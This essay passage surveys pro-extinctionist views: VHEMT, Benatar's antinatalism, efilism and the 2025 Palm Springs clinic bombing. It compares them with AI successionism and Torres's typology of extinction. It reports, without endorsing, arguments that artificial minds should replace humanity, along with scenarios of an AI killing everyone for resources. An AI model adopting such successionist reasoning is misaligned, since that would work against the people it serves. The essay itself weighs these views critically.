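Other pessimists argue from how badly things are going now rather than from the nature of existence. Torres calls this empirical pessimism and in 2025 collected figures in support of it. About 735 million people are malnourished, some 50 million live in modern slavery, 280 million have depression and around 800 million children have lead poisoning. Human extinction would end all of this. But the figures leave out everything that goes well, and much of the suffering has causes that people know how to remove, such as lead, so it is a better argument for removing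 those causes than for having no children.

VHEMT bases its case on the harm that people do to nature and other animals, and some academic philosophers defend this reasoning. They describe having a child as a gamble that later generations will behave better than present ones. Parents may change their own habits, but they have very little control over their descendants' habits, and humanity's record of reform is poor. This argument improves on Knight's remark about one breeding pair because it doesn't assume that a relapse is certain. But it addresses only the odds, and whether a gamble is reasonable also depends on how much there is to win.

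The same philosophers reply to people who want the species to survive for its own sake. They argue that humanity is not itself a human being, so it has no welfare and nobody can owe it anything. If species do matter in themselves, they argue, losing one to save thousands is a good exchange, but this holds only if species are roughly equal in value, which most further-loss theorists deny. And if what counts is that many people would like humanity to continue, they add that these people are far outnumbered by the animals whose lives would go better without it.

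The arguments from suffering and the argument from nature also differ on what should come after us. Many wild animals starve, fall ill or are eaten soon after birth. Benatar defines antinatalism as the view that it is wrong to bring any new sentient being into existence, so on his account the birth of a wild deer is also a harm. For Knight, the whole purpose of human extinction is to let such animals be born, so VHEMT's case depends on life being worth having, at least for other species.

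### Voluntary and violent means

Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and then die in the ordinary way, from a "killing-extinction". He accepts only the first, and thinks people should keep the legal right to have children even though it is wrong to use it. VHEMT takes practically the same position, as do most pro-extinctionists.

The Church of Euthanasia, led by the artist Chris Korda, is harder to classify. It promoted suicide, which Knight rejects, but it is unclear how literally it meant its slogans. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* describes it as an antinatalist group whose protests drew on Dada, an art movement that used deliberate nonsense as a form of attack.

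The Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a cancer on the biosphere and supported omnicide, the killing of everyone, by an individual or small group without anybody else's consent. In its second issue, VHEMT's newsletter interviewed the Front's "spokesorganism", who used the name Geophilus and supported involuntary sterilisation. The interview did not imply endorsement, and Knight had disowned involuntary extinction in the first issue. But the Front wanted humanity gone for essentially the same reason he did. The two groups differ because Knight also believes that killing people is wrong, which no argument about the state of the biosphere can establish. Academic defenders of his view justify this belief by arguing that existing people have rights that people who never exist lack.

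Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, is a small online movement that wants to end all sentient life. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres describes it as antinatalism combined with pro-mortalism, the view that suicide, and on some readings murder, can be justified because it spares people further suffering. Torres thinks it rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to reduce suffering. On that view, the surest way to reduce suffering is to leave nobody who can suffer. Efilists talk of a red button that would erase the world, which they say they would press without hesitation. Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists.

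Not all efilists favour violence. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, notes that Reddit's efilism forum had rules against violent speech before Reddit banned the forum, although the moderators may partly have been trying to comply with Reddit's own rules. GNET also found that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or openly called for it.

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him, injured four other people and gutted the clinic, according to the Associated Press report *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (Raza and Tucker, 2025). The clinic had no patients that day, and its embryos survived. The FBI called the attack terrorism. The Department of Justice's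 *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes it to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" and announces the arrest of a second man, Daniel Park, on a charge of supplying Bartkus with materials. Park died in federal custody within weeks of his arrest, before standing trial.

Benatar responded in The Philosophical Salon that journalists, like the bomber, Bartkus, had misunderstood antinatalism. Bartkus had called himself a pro-mortalist, a view much more closely connected with killing, but most coverage focused on his antinatalism. Benatar opposes pro-mortalism because he thinks death is a serious harm, so ending a life always does harm that never starting one avoids. He also thinks that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when life has become worse than death.

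The appeal to rights is the more important of these. If every birth is a harm and only the total amount of harm matters, then one death that prevented many births might count as a gain. Benatar is not a utilitarian and does not reason this way, but a reader who took his view of birth without his view of rights could. VHEMT is open to the same misreading. It appears to have published no response to the bombing, though Knight's 1991 disclaimer would apply to it. Bartkus's objections concerned suffering and the fact that nobody consents to being born, not ecology.

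### Torres's own position

Torres wrote in 2025, "I am not a pro-extinctionist," but admitted some sympathy with the arguments from philosophical pessimism, present suffering and the environment. Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications" and wants to prevent extinction because almost any likely way it could happen would involve suffering and death on a scale nobody can properly imagine. One qualification is that Torres is also drawn to some further-loss views, including one they call humanism.

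A 2026 reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, argues that Torres did not adequately review the work of philosophers and bioethicists before accusing them of neglecting the subject. Even if this criticism is right, it doesn't affect the distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct.

Torres's position on humanity's future has a more serious difficulty. In the Truthdig essay, Torres writes that our species should "survive and flourish" and urges readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms", having just listed VHEMT among them. An equivalence theorist has good reason to oppose the Gaia Liberation Front and the efilists who defend violence, but would have nothing to object to if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered. Torres has to rely on humanism to oppose VHEMT's goal even in that case.

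## Why does Torres compare VHEMT with AI successionism?

Torres urged readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms", but was more concerned about AI successionism than about VHEMT. AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. VHEMT volunteers and successionists can both look forward to a world without *Homo sapiens*, though volunteers hope to leave it to other animals and successionists to machines.

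### The case for being replaced

AI successionism is slightly older than VHEMT. In 1989, two years before Knight's first newsletter, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he had "cheerfully" concluded that humanity would not last another hundred years. He expected machines to start designing and building themselves, and thought of them as the children of human minds. Torres quotes him in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay published in Truthdig in early 2024.

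Google's co-founder Larry Page holds a similar view, though the usual evidence for it is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page argue with Elon Musk about AI, wrote in a 2017 book that Page sees digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thinks things will almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Torres quotes this summary as if the words were Page's own. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism", meaning prejudice against minds made of silicon. In Tegmark's account, Page welcomes digital life but never calls for human extinction.

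Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), was blunter in 2023, when he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told the reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

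In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on what he calls a worthy successor. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes his definition: a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the ruler of the future. Faggella thinks creating one is ultimately the only moral aim of advanced AI. His podcast has a series on the same theme. In *Martin Rees*, he introduces an episode with the British cosmologist by writing that, for Rees, the loss of our species would not be the true tragedy. This is Faggella's wording, and Rees may put it differently.

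These are mostly statements of belief. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), offers an argument:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We can design them without human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever it costs us relatively little, even if different beings will then exist.
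4. The land, energy and materials that keep people alive would support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings.
5. We should therefore arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller bases the third step on a more familiar principle, that we should not enrich ourselves by leaving later generations a damaged climate. The people born into that climate could not complain that we had made them worse off, since under other policies different people would have been born. If the damage is still wrong, it must be because it makes the future worse, whoever lives in it. Shiller sees no good reason why we should be obliged to avoid making the future worse but not to make it better. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits did not count, we could hardly do anything.

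Anyone who agrees with Narveson that nobody has a claim to be created can reject the third step, but then needs another explanation of why ruining the climate is wrong. Shiller calls this an extreme view with few supporters. He thinks doubting the first step is more reasonable, because we may never be able to tell whether an artificial mind is conscious.

His proposal is much gentler than its conclusion sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He would not bar anyone from having children, and calls replacement "good and decent" without calling it a duty. He would accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity. He invites sceptics to read the argument as a *reductio*, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one of the assumptions is false.

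Shiller's last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. If those offspring could also grow food and staff hospitals, they would prevent the collapse that Swanson and Tayman foresee in a childless world, so a peaceful ending is easier to imagine under Shiller's plan than under Knight's.

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres's own book called *Human Extinction*, which came out in 2023 with a 2024 imprint, distinguishes at least six types of extinction. Three of them matter for this comparison, and Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explained them to readers of the magazine Salon:

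- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Every final extinction is also terminal, but not every terminal extinction is final. Torres gives the example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. That would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would still exist. It would also be normative extinction, because nobody hoped to leave behind a universe of paperclips.

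Torres contrasted VHEMT with the successionists in these terms in the June 2025 Truthdig essay on the Palm Springs bombing. On this account, VHEMT wants final extinction because intelligent successors might go on destroying nature. Successionists think final extinction would be a tragedy, but they accept or welcome terminal extinction as long as a worthy successor takes over. The successor's worthiness is essential because the paperclip maker would also prevent final extinction, and hardly any successionist wants that outcome.

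Torres developed the comparison over about two years. The June 2023 Salon article contains the definitions but does not mention VHEMT. Torres wrote it in response to a public statement by leading AI researchers and executives calling for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Torres argued that some of the signatories cared about final and normative extinction, not terminal extinction. In the early 2024 essay, Torres listed "radical environmentalists" alongside Page, Moravec and Sutton but still named no environmental group. The main difference Torres saw then was consent. Most environmentalists and pessimists insist that extinction be voluntary, whereas a successionist who considers the machines inevitable need not care whether people agree. In the 2025 essay, Torres named VHEMT and shifted the emphasis from consent to successors.

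Torres borrowed the idea of a shared "revolt against humanity" from the critic Adam Kirsch. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of Kirsch's book in The New Atlantis, says it is unclear whether all the environmental thinkers in the book want literal extinction. Torres's description of VHEMT has a similar problem, because it fits Volunteers but not Supporters.

The table below also includes the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres often cites. Ord is a longtermist, meaning he considers our effects on the distant future one of the most important matters in ethics. He wrote in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today".

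| | Reason | Means | Successor wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHEMT | Other species would recover | Everyone freely stops having children | |
| Benatar | Being born is always a harm | People freely have fewer children, then none | No sentient being |
| Efilism | Life involves suffering | Some efilists would use force | None |
| Shiller | Artificial beings could live better lives | Gradual replacement without force | Artificial minds |
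| Ord | Humanity should reach its full potential | | Transformed descendants |

Ord's entry is blank because he does not call for the extinction of *Homo sapiens* and so has proposed no means of bringing it about. Torres would write "none" in VHEMT's blank, but it is unclear from Knight's own writings whether that is correct.

The table also shows that Torres's two contrasts, consent and successors, divide people differently. Shiller's method is almost the same as Knight's, but they want opposite things to happen after human extinction. Efilists agree with VHEMT, as Torres describes it, that nobody should succeed us, but some of them would press the red button without asking for consent.

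### Does VHEMT reject successors?

Knight came close to the subject of AI successionism in the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's first newsletter, which looked forward to a world where the air is clean, the plants flourish and "the civilization is silent". A planet full of busy machines would not fit that description, but Knight was writing about the absence of people and probably did not have machines in mind.

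The other place is VHEMT's ecology page, where he answers whether another species would do the same thing after us. He thinks this "highly unlikely", because no other species is known to have taken our evolutionary path. He adds that very clever beings may tend to wipe themselves out quickly, which could explain why we have seen no sign of aliens. He considers only species that evolve, not ones that people build.

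Torres infers VHEMT's view of artificial successors, which is reasonable if the successors would need mines, factories and power stations. Knight's worry about survivors rebuilding the population would apply even more strongly to them, since a digital mind could be copied in far less time than it takes to raise a child. But Torres also attributes to VHEMT a belief that creatures like us are "programmed to destroy the biosphere", and Knight is less fatalistic. He writes that people have a chance to prove they "can behave benignly despite our biological heritage". He blames much of the damage on that heritage, which a machine would not share.

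Other writers have combined the two programmes. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argues that developing intelligent machines and then dying out would be the best thing for humans and also for the rest of life on Earth. In 2010, a writer for IEET, a transhumanist institute, replied to VHEMT directly. The writer agreed that more people should have fewer children, but suggested gradually converting humans into "something improved" instead of phasing them out. (Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.)

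Shiller also argues on environmental grounds that a large artificial population could live on some of the Earth's resources and return the rest of the planet to its natural state. A Volunteer might accept that. In a footnote, however, Shiller says he finds a stronger thesis about as plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial beings too. He thinks this would replace the desperate lives of wild animals with excellent ones, but it would also destroy the wild animals that Knight wants human extinction to save.

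### Indifference to human survival

Torres admits that many of the people in the second group do not say they want *Homo sapiens* to disappear. Some don't mind what happens to it once posthumans exist, a view Torres calls extinction neutralism. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel, for example, expects that some "legacy humans" might live on among their successors. Torres argues that extinction neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice", because people would consume resources that their successors could put to better use, so the successors would have good reason to get rid of them.

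Knight's own evidence gives this argument some support. Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting them gone, by taking their habitat. A posthuman civilisation indifferent to us might do the same.

That shows neutralism could be dangerous, but its practical implications still differ from those of pro-extinctionism. If somebody proposed a treaty reserving half of the Earth for unmodified humans forever, a neutralist would have no objection in principle, while Shiller's argument would count against setting aside so much land for beings who make poorer use of it. Torres's prediction also assumes that the successors would care more about efficiency than about the people already alive. The successors Ord has in mind are moral agents, who might refuse to kill people for their resources. Doubt about whether anyone can reliably build such beings is a good reason to worry about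 the neutralists' plans, even if the neutralists mean well.

### Would successors count as humanity?

Whether a takeover by machines would be "human extinction" depends on the definition of "humanity". Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not as a particular species. Ord extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Under these definitions, humanity could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

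Torres calls this a linguistic trick. Most people who hear that we must prevent human extinction take it to mean that our species should survive, so they agree to something the speaker may not mean. The warning is fair for public statements, although Bostrom and Ord state their definitions in print.

They also have reasons for not defining humanity by species alone. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but there would be no more science, art or complex language, and many people would feel that humanity had ended. She also imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who can stay alive but never rebuild the population. But if we care about humanity mainly for what people can do, it is harder to explain why a machine that could do the same things would not be enough.

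Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by AI would end humanity however brilliant the machines were. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that bodies matter because we care that our own kind writes the symphonies, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

Knight and the successionists both reject special loyalty to our own species, a deeper similarity than their shared acceptance of terminal extinction. Page calls such loyalty speciesism, Shiller compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and Knight puts the tiger above Shakespeare. If it is legitimate to care especially about our own species, all three are missing something important. Finneron-Burns's definition cannot by itself establish that they are, because a successionist could accept it,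 agree that humanity would end, and still prefer what came next.

### The TESCREAL label

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group the ideologies behind successionism under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Torres, these ideologies together form a plan to re-engineer humanity, colonise space and fill it with enormous numbers of happy digital people.

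Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share such assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Brennan argues that people who share assumptions can still want opposite things, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all, although an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans.

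Torres counts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists because Yudkowsky once said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. Yet he wants AI research to stop indefinitely, because he expects that AI built with current knowledge would kill everyone. His answer to the hypothetical reveals what he values most, but he campaigns to prevent the outcome that Torres fears. Knight, by contrast, asks people to stop having children, which would end the species if everyone agreed.

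Torres makes a similar case against Musk, who in late 2023 described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists" and considered himself a humanist. Torres calls him an extinctionist too, because his company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI. But a person with a brain implant still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and several more things would have to happen before implants led to a world without people.

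Torres's 2025 essay partly meets Brennan's objection, because its category of extinction neutralism allows for people who do not actively want our species gone. But Torres writes there that adherents of these ideologies are "no less set on eliminating our species" than the efilists. That is true of very few of them, and not obviously true even of Shiller, who would leave the choice to each couple.

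Torres concentrates on Silicon Valley mainly because of its power. VHEMT has no money or officers, and it can succeed only if everyone agrees. Page co-founded the company that owns Google DeepMind, a leading developer of advanced AI, and a company that built machines that could displace people would not need anyone's consent. If even a few people in positions like his think replacement would be fine, they could do far more harm than Knight or a lone bomber.

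It is hard to establish how many people in AI hold successionist views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox that he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", but he did not name them. Faggella says that researchers from all the top Western laboratories came to his symposium, though attending does not mean they agreed with him. The evidence about effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, is mixed. One issue of its newsletter lists human flourishing among its core values, while another says the ideology "isn't human-centric". Its leading theorist, Guillaume Verdon, confirmed in 2022 that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human.
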